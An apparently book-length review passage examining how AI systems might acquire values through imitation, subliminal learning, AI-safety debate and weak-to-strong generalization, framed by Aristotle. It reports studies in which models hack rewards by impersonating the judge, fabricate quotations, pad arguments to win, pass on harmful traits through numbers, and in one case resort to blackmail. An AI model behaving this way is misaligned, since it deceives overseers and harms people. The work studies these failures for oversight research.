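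The comparisons can also come from a language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers save money by giving a model written instructions for judging answers. That model also has to recognize good answers, and it learned to do so largely from text and judgments that people produced. Some reward models learn from weak labels or none at all, so it is less obvious where their ability to recognize good answers comes from.

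## Imitation: copying conduct without knowing its point

A developer can give a system good conduct to copy instead of collecting verdicts. To make an assistant tactful, the developer gathers remarks by tactful people and trains a model to produce similar ones. Nobody has to say what is good about the remarks or compare them with worse ones. The worry is that the model will only learn to sound tactful, without understanding the point of tact. Aristotle considered a similar worry about people.

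### Just acts and just people

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. He then raises the objection that anyone who does just acts seems to be just already, as anyone who writes grammatically seems to know grammar already. If so, people who are not yet just could not become just this way. Unlike Meno's puzzle about how a learner recognizes virtue, this puzzle is about how a learner acquires it.

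Aristotle replies that the puzzle is wrong even about grammar. Someone can write a correct sentence by luck or from dictation, but he is a grammarian only when the sentence comes from his own knowledge. Virtue requires more than a skill does. A sentence is correct however it was produced, but a person acts justly only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a firm character. Aristotle says the knowledge counts for little and the other two conditions for everything, and that people come to meet those two by doing just acts often. So a girl who shares her toys because her father told her to has done what a just person would do, but not yet in the way a just person does it. For an AI system, the knowledge is close to recognizing a value, and the choice and firm character are close to adopting it.

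This doesn't explain how repeating an act could lead anyone to choose it for its own sake. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, finds the explanation in Aristotle's remarks about pleasure. The girl starts by taking it on trust that sharing is just, which Aristotle calls "the that." By sharing under guidance, she comes to enjoy it for being just. She has learned for herself that sharing is worth doing only once she enjoys it in this way. She still lacks "the because," an understanding of why sharing is just, which full virtue requires.

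On this reading, practice teaches a learner something that instruction alone could not, but it doesn't work on every learner. Aristotle says that throwing a stone into the air ten thousand times would not train it to move upward, while people are naturally able to acquire virtues that they don't have by nature. The learner needs only this ability to acquire the virtue, much as a network must be able to reach a concept but need not already grasp it. It is harder to say whether copying can do for a network what practice does for the girl. Training penalizes the network for producing the wrong words, and nothing in that procedure obviously corresponds to coming to enjoy justice.

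### Copying one step at a time

*Imitation learning* trains a system on records of what a demonstrator did in each situation. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the model learns to predict the demonstrator's next action, as a language model learns in pretraining to predict the next word. Fine-tuning a model on sample answers is also behavior cloning. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that demonstrations can convey behavior that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

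The method's weakness is that its examples cover only situations the demonstrators got into. A robot that grips the cup slightly off center may soon see it at an angle no demonstration included. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which would take it further from the examples. An assistant that copies tactful people could drift in a similar way. Such people rarely insult anyone, so an assistant that does has few examples of how to recover.

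The damage can grow with the square of the length of the task, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains by the copier's inability to get back on track. Suppose a copier has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets everything wrong from then on. Over *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is approximately

0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + *T*) = 0.001 × *T*(*T* + 1) ÷ 2

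A copier that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, and never recovers from one, averages 0.055 wrong steps in a task of 10 steps and about 5 in a task of 100, so a task ten times as long has roughly 90 times as many wrong steps. A copier that recovered after each mistake would average only 0.1 wrong steps in 100.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a standard remedy called DAgger, short for "data aggregation." The copier acts on its own, an expert gives the correct action for each situation the copier reached, and the copier trains again with these cases added. The expert therefore has to recognize the right action even in situations an expert would not have got into.

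It is less clear how much the remedy helps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, consulting the expert gives no advantage over behavior cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) acknowledges that many experiments have found an advantage, but suggests that it may come from something other than the length of the task.

### Copying the tone of a better model

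In 2023, many developers hoped to match OpenAI's ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this on models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, using up to 150 million tokens of data. Most of the examples were conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

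Tests of knowledge gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about the kind of topics Wikipedia covers. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Model | Before copying | After copying ChatGPT's conversations | After copying about 6,000 answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

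The copies had learned mostly style from the conversations. The share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copies did so 81% of the time, up from 13%. In one example, a copy explained a machine-learning method in the same confident format as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong.

A confident tone helps readers only if the writer is usually right, and the copies had picked up the tone without the knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues warn that copying a better model can make this worse, because training rewards the student for guessing when the examples contain facts it doesn't know.

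The copies did pick up some of ChatGPT's restraint. They produced less toxic text than the original models, even though nobody had trained them separately to do so. So copying may pass on behavior more easily than knowledge, which is encouraging for anyone trying to instill a value. But avoiding toxic text is partly a matter of style, so this doesn't show that the copies cared about anyone's feelings.

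All these models are now very old, and the negative result applies to weak students that learned from a limited set of examples. Copying a stronger model has since worked much better in some cases. Training on worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 was also imitation, and it helped a large model much more than small ones. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion that a better starting model matters more than additional examples.

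### Doing better than the demonstrators

A learner that copies its demonstrators can inherit their faults along with their skills. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that if several experts contribute equally to the examples and a model reproduces their mixture of choices exactly, its average score is the average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best of them.

But a model doesn't have to choose in proportion to what it has seen. Suppose three chess players each face a choice between two moves, and each picks the better move in 70% of positions, independently of the others. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right in

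0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

or 78.4% of positions. A copier that picks moves as often as the players do is right 70% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move is right 78.4% of the time. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move with the probability it has learned, and near zero it almost always chooses the most probable one.

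Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess. The models saw the moves and results, but not the ratings or rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, and another from players rated up to 1300. At a temperature near zero, both played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Its training games were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' mistakes are not scattered enough for a vote to remove them.

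The improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, and the vote removes many of the blunders.

The model chose good moves more often than its demonstrators did, though no one had to mark those moves for it and it didn't need to recognize them as good. An assistant trained the same way could be more reliably tactful than any of the people it learned from. The method fails if most of the demonstrators make the same mistake. If each of the three players is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. An assistant that learned from people who usually flatter would flatter more consistently than they do.

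Zhang and colleagues claim only that the method removes errors, and say they have no evidence that it produces solutions beyond a human expert's. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources, called skill selection and skill generalization. In experiments with simulated experts who each know different things, diverse training data helped there too.

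### A preference learned from numbers

In all these cases, the examples displayed the conduct that the model was supposed to copy. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tried to remove every trace of it from the examples. They prompted a language model, the *teacher*, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, on them. The student became much more likely to say that it preferred owls. The same happened with other animals and trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code or mathematical reasoning instead of lists of numbers. Even harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student this way.

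In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) replicated the effect, but with uneven results. They trained each student on 10,000 answers. A student whose teacher was prompted to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. But some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher loved, and one of the three models tested showed almost no effect.

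The student doesn't seem to learn by recognizing the trait in the numbers. Cloud and colleagues could not find it by reading the data. Language models asked to look for it failed to detect it reliably, and so did a model given the examples in its prompt. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

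A reader could not recognize a list of numbers as an example of loving owls, but training on such lists still changed what the student said it liked. This counts directly against the objection's first premise, that a learner must see which features make something an example of a value.

A toy example shows how this is possible. A teacher and a student model each have two weights, *a* and *b*, which start at zero. Each model's answer on number tasks is *a* + 2*b*, and its preference for owls is *a*. Raising the teacher's *a* to 1 makes it prefer owls, but also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. The student then trains only to match that number answer. Because the answer is twice as sensitive to *b*, each training step moves *b* twice as far as *a*, and the student ends with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4. Its number answer is now 1, but its preference for owls has also risen from 0 to 0.2.

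A student with a different design might gain no liking for owls from the same training. If its liking were 2*a* − *b*, the result would be 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a whole training run will pass on every trait, so the uneven results don't contradict it.

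It also doesn't fully explain teachers whose preference comes from a prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state. Training gives the student a similar vector. Reversing that change in the student removed more than half of the behavior associated with the trait.

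### What the shared starting point contributes

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. The objector can therefore reply that the student already had a concept of owls and could already write as someone who loves them, so the numbers may only have brought out something that was there.

There is evidence that a student must already recognize a trait to acquire it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested students from different points in pretraining. In one set of experiments, students from a very early point acquired almost none of a teacher's preference for bears, while later ones acquired it. Blank and colleagues found that a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not pass to students of one model, and that steering vectors for those animals did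 not affect the model's favorites either. They conclude that traits must be well represented in the model to transfer. But a modern language model surely has the concept of a rabbit. There just seems to be no simple internal change that would make this one favor rabbits, so the result doesn't show that the student must recognize the trait beforehand.

A simpler experiment by Cloud and colleagues is harder for the objector to explain. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, then used it as a teacher for a student that had started from the same random weights. The student's training included no handwritten digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes, yet the student learned to classify digits, which the random network they both started from could not do. A shared starting point can therefore help without supplying the ability, simply because the same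 change to the weights has similar effects in both networks.

Two later studies also suggest that the numbers don't work through their meaning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, which strengthened the effect. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They calculated how each number in a set of random lists would affect a model's answer about its favorite animal, then left selected numbers out of the training. This changed the animal that models named, and the most effective numbers differed from model to model. The preference still had a source in the researchers' choice of numbers, since their calculation had to refer to the favorite animal.

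The shared base is not strictly necessary either. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small models and counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% passed, and their median gain was only 0.8 points. Preferences also transferred weakly between models with different architectures.

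What the student acquires may fall well short of a value. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to their teacher's trait, even when the teacher hated it. Students of a teacher that loved owls named them as their favorite 9% of the time, while students of one that hated owls never did. So part of what passes to the student is *salience*, a readiness to apply the concept, rather than a liking for the thing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the preference weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. Such a preference lacks the firm character that Aristotle required and is too unstable to count as an adopted value.

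Traits can also pass between models in ordinary development. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Engels and Nanda traced both traits largely to the model that had written Gemini's fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the traits, but leaving those prompts out of the fine-tuning data did not. Subliminal learning is only one of seven explanations they consider, and they don't know which features of the examples carried the traits.

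## Debate: what the judge must be able to recognize

People who can recognize a backflip may still be unable to tell whether a long proof or a large program from a more capable system is correct. To help the human judge, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that a second AI attack the first AI's answer and that the judge rule on the point where the two finally disagree.

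### How a debate trains a model

1. Two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, receive the same question and argue for opposite answers.
2. They take turns making short statements that support their own answer or attack the other's.
3. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Since Alice and Bob are copies, this trains a single model to play both parts.

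After training, the model can simply answer questions, without a debate. (In the original proposal the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, but most experiments assign them opposite sides.)

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue over where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters have now narrowed the dispute to how long a passport takes, so the judge doesn't have to weigh the beaches against the weather. The method relies on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test.

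### From a long claim to one check

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, gives some reason for hope. A judge working alone can settle only questions it can answer itself. With one helper, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, like a sudoku. Irving and colleagues prove that with two opponents who play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can work out with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Bigger questions may need longer debates, but only moderately longer.

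In their example of counting primes, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. At each step she has to say how many primes are in each half of the disputed range, and Bob says which half she has wrong.

| Disputed range | Alice's claim | How she divides it | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
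| 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Twenty steps would be enough for a range of about a million numbers. The judge has to add small numbers and know what a prime is, but never has to count the primes. If Alice gives the true count, Bob has no winning challenge.

Ordinary disputes can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one model writes a large program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, the programmer traces it step by step, and the argument moves to a single library call. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the program.

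The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, so Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. In their small experiment with handwritten digits, a network that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and neither could lie about what a pixel looked like, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

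### Judges who know less than the debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement known as *consultancy*.

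| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When the researchers selected the most persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. The debate result is encouraging because training also selects for persuasion. But the judges could rely on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could have invented a story in which the wrong answer was right.

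Earlier experiments used people as debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debates of one or two turns had not significantly helped judges with such questions. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers on the 2023 paper recounts that they ran longer debates and hired half of New York University's debate team, and that their judges did better with debate than with a single adviser.

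Debate's benefit is harder to show when the judge can already see everything the debaters see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser throughout. When only the debaters had an article to read, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. On mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden from the judge, it helped a little or not at all. When the stronger model chose its own answer and chose wrongly, the judge noticed much more often if an opponent argued against it, an advantage that matters for training.

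Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, may explain some of these mixed results. They studied code and logic puzzles in which one model proposed a solution and another criticized it. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a judge who accepts an objection without checking it isn't recognizing whether the solution is wrong.

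A cooperative format may suit weak judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the two models worked toward agreement than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

People seem to get more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The accuracy of weighted votes among several people rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. With models as judges, the results ranged from clear gains to losses.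 GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half to challenge. A dishonest Alice can try to arrange things so that he doesn't.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but finding them could take longer than anyone has. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into four ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. One of these four claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which, so he has to guess. If he guesses wrong, Alice divides that range again, and he ends up disputing something true and losing, even though he knows she is lying. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*,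 and it had already come up in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that part until it reaches something a person can judge. Alice earns a reward when Bob's probability is off in the direction she said.

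Bob doesn't know which of the four ranges contains the factor, so he gives each a 1 in 4 chance. The range Alice picks probably doesn't contain it, in which case his estimate is off by only a quarter. If she divides that range into four, he gives each part a 1 in 16 chance, and after another division, 1 in 64. His errors become too small to earn her much, and she can't do better because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

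Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's gains small on average without doing vastly more computation than she does. An honest Alice can still win, provided that she can answer every part of her argument and that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a majority will still say so unless a quarter of those favorable studies turn out to be wrong. A proof that needs all 20 of its steps is much more fragile, because a 5% doubt about each step could be enough to make it certain that one of them is wrong. Arguments of the fragile kind may lose even when they are correct. (The version of July 2026 changes the definition of stability, after an error turned up in the original theorem.)

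### When the dispute is about what matters

Debate, like reward modeling, depends on what the judge can recognize. The judge in a debate only has to recognize whether a single step is correct, such as a claim that 15 is prime, but a developer who wants to teach a value needs to know what the steps would be for that value.

Suppose Alice and Bob have each drafted a message to a colleague whose presentation went badly. Alice's is warm and leaves out how bored the audience was, while Bob's mentions it. If they disagree about whether the colleague asked for frank comments, the judge can read her email. Now suppose the email does ask for frankness, but she has to give the talk again in an hour and is already nervous. Alice and Bob accept all of this and still disagree, because Alice thinks the colleague's nerves matter more and Bob thinks her request does. The judge can't settle this by looking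 anything up, and has to decide which message is more tactful by whatever standard of tact the judge already has.

In Irving and colleagues' proof, the judge is a fixed procedure, and perfect play leads to whatever answer follows from that procedure. Prover-estimator debate also ends with a human judgment that the proof assumes is correct. A judge who consistently mistakes flattery for tact would therefore reward flattery, and better debaters would only find more of the flattery that this judge likes.

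Debate could still help a good deal with values. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts, and settling those leaves the judge a narrower question than "Is this plan acceptable?" A judge who would answer the broad question badly might answer the narrower one well. But values often have to be weighed against each other, and a debate follows one line of argument at a time. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarize all the considerations and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations simply add up, but are unsure about other cases. Tact looks like one of those, since a joke can soften a criticism or make it crueler, depending on the rest of the message.

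A defender of debate can reply that judges don't have to keep the standards they start with. Someone who thinks tact means saying only pleasant things might hear a good argument and change their mind. People in Carro and colleagues' experiment did abandon false beliefs after reading debates. But these were beliefs about facts, and a judge can change a verdict without changing the standard behind it. A change of standard should affect other cases too. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related point that the debate had not covered, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference well within chance.

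Rhetorical tricks also sway people's verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In some versions, one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or other tricks, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one model.

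The detective stories have a culprit, so anyone can see when persuasion has gone wrong, but a dispute about whether kindness matters more than frankness has no answer we can look up. If a judge changes sides after such a debate, we can't tell from that alone whether the judge has learned something or given in to a better talker. Irving and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the answer: asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If it is still going back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working, though a settled opinion could still be wrong.

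Irving and colleagues asked in 2018 whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments, and proposed testing this on questions where people answering alone tend to be biased. The experiments above don't run that test, because they all use questions with known answers. Some members of Carro's group had earlier run debates on subjective questions and found that judges could favor whichever debater spoke second. A further question is whether argument can give someone a value they lacked altogether.

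### What the debaters learn

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to debate solutions to competition mathematics problems. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, another, Bob, criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. In a second run, Alice had no critic.

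Without Bob as a critic, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments in which she posed as the judge or Bob. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. When Bob could object, her accuracy held up and peaked higher.

| Training | Alice's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
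| Answer key instead of a judge | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The judge could solve only about 67% of these problems on its own, so Alice, who was trained on the judge's verdicts, became better at them than the judge.

Bob's training was less reassuring. In one version, his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, but he learned to attack correct solutions because he earned nothing when Alice won. The judge favored long arguments, so when the researchers didn't limit the length of his criticism, he made it longer until he was winning almost every debate. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge further, he made up quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless the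 rules prevent it.

The same pressure can work in the developer's favor. When the instructions told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore them and solve the problems, apparently because a correct solution was the easier way to win. In both roles, training instilled whatever persuaded this judge, including honest work where the judge could recognize it and bluffing where the judge could not.

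In a further experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob. He learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. So a model that can recognize a correct answer may still have trouble getting a weaker judge to accept it. For a value such as tact, there is no answer key to reveal this problem, so the developer would see only that the judge preferred something else.

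## Weak supervision and no supervision of a stronger model

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts. A developer could instead train a strong model on the judge's unaided verdicts, mistakes included, and hope that it learns what the judge was trying to recognize. If the model then does better than the judge, the improvement probably comes from what the model had already learned before this training.

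### A small model labels for a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were worried about future systems whose work people can't evaluate, such as a million lines of extremely complicated code. No such system existed at the time, so they used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the system.

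1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on half of a set of correctly labeled examples.
2. The supervisor labels the other half and makes some mistakes.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct labels, to see how well the student could have done.

They report the result as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

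PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor sorts 60% of new remarks correctly into tactful and tactless, the student sorts 75% correctly, and the copy trained on correct labels sorts 90% correctly. The PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copied all of its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, would have a PGR of 0.

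The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, some of them about ethics, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. In the third task, reward modeling, the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. The PGR there was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to pass on values through a reward model.

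Burns and colleagues explain the successes by saying that the student didn't have to learn anything from the labels. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows." This is also the objector's position.

But a student can beat its supervisor without such knowledge. If the supervisor's mistakes are random, they tend to cancel out, as they did for the chess models that outplayed the people they learned from. Burns and colleagues confirmed this in a simple test on science questions, using a classifier that read a model's internal state. The student became much more accurate than its labels when they flipped correct labels at random, but it barely improved on the supervisor when the supervisor's mistakes were systematic and easy for the student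 to reproduce. A small language model's mistakes are mostly systematic, so prior knowledge is the more likely explanation for the language results.

The PGR can't show whether training teaches the strong model something new or elicits what it already knows. Its ceiling is the score of a model trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues take that score to reflect everything the strong model knows, but the model may also have learned something from the labels. So the PGR measures how much of the benefit of correct labels a developer can get from flawed ones. Distinguishing teaching from elicitation requires a measure such as excess description length.

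### When the student copies the mistakes

Training rewards the student for matching its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, so with unlimited data the student should end up copying the supervisor perfectly. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment, describes this in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for "what the supervisor would say" than for the correct rule, but the student starts out with a strong bias toward the correct rule. Enough mistaken labels will outweigh that bias, as with a labeler who falls for smooth lies.

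Something like this happened in practice when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the end of its first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues estimated the effect of this decline by using the correct labels to pick the best moment to stop training, which a real developer couldn't do. Stopping then raised the PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points.

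They also found a remedy that needs no correct labels. It replaces each label with a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current verdict:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives a remark a 0.3 chance of being tactful and the student gives it 0.8. The student's estimate is counted as a yes, or 1. For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rises to 0.75, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary training would have moved the student's estimate from 0.8 toward 0.3, but this *confidence loss* moves it up slightly. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks went from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students the method was slightly worse than ordinary training. Since the largest students do best with three quarters of the weight on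 their own answers, their knowledge is unlikely to come from the labels.

Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this, because their students had never been trained to predict the outputs of small language models. A future system trained on a vast amount of human writing will be very good at predicting what people say, including their errors.

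To test this, they made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, such as "I think this is correct," and then asking for the student's view. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it. The added sentence gave the student an easier way to match the labels without removing any of its knowledge. So even if a model already recognizes the intended concept, training on weak labels may lead it to use a different one.

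### Salience and leakage

Whether weak labels bring out the right concept seems to depend on its salience, the model's readiness to apply it. Burns and colleagues increased salience in the reward-modeling task by first training the student to predict the text of the answers, both the good and the bad, without saying which ones people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The student had learned nothing new about anyone's preferences, at least not directly. (Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so they may have given something away.)

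In another test, they trained a linear probe on correct labels to read the right answers from the large model's internal state. The probe was right 72% of the time on average, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels. When they first fine-tuned the large model on the supervisor's faulty labels and then trained the probe, its accuracy rose to 78%. So training on partly wrong labels had made the right concept easier to find. It is debatable whether this counts as elicitation, because the training changed how the model represented the concept as well as whether it used it.

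Burns and colleagues also worried that the tasks were too familiar. The pretraining text probably included science questions much like the test questions, and it certainly included chess games by good players. If a system knows things no human knows, it will not have read them anywhere, and such knowledge may be harder to bring out.

They also tested this on images, using student models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and one trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the PGR is 7.6 ÷ 18.3, or about 0.42. Before this training the student could not have labeled a picture "beagle", because it had no names for anything, but it had evidently learned to represent differences that the names could attach to. This fits the view that much of the student's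 success comes from prior learning, but it doesn't support Meno's stronger demand that the learner already be able to sort the examples.

### Replications and a proof

EleutherAI used a supervisor with half a billion weights and a student with 8 billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Several attempts to improve on this result mostly failed. For example, having the student relabel its own training data did not consistently help, and the evidence that the confidence loss helped was weak, perhaps because the models were too small. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. It also points out that a student that kept relabeling its own data might drift toward whatever rule is most salient to it, even if that rule has nothing to do with the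 task.

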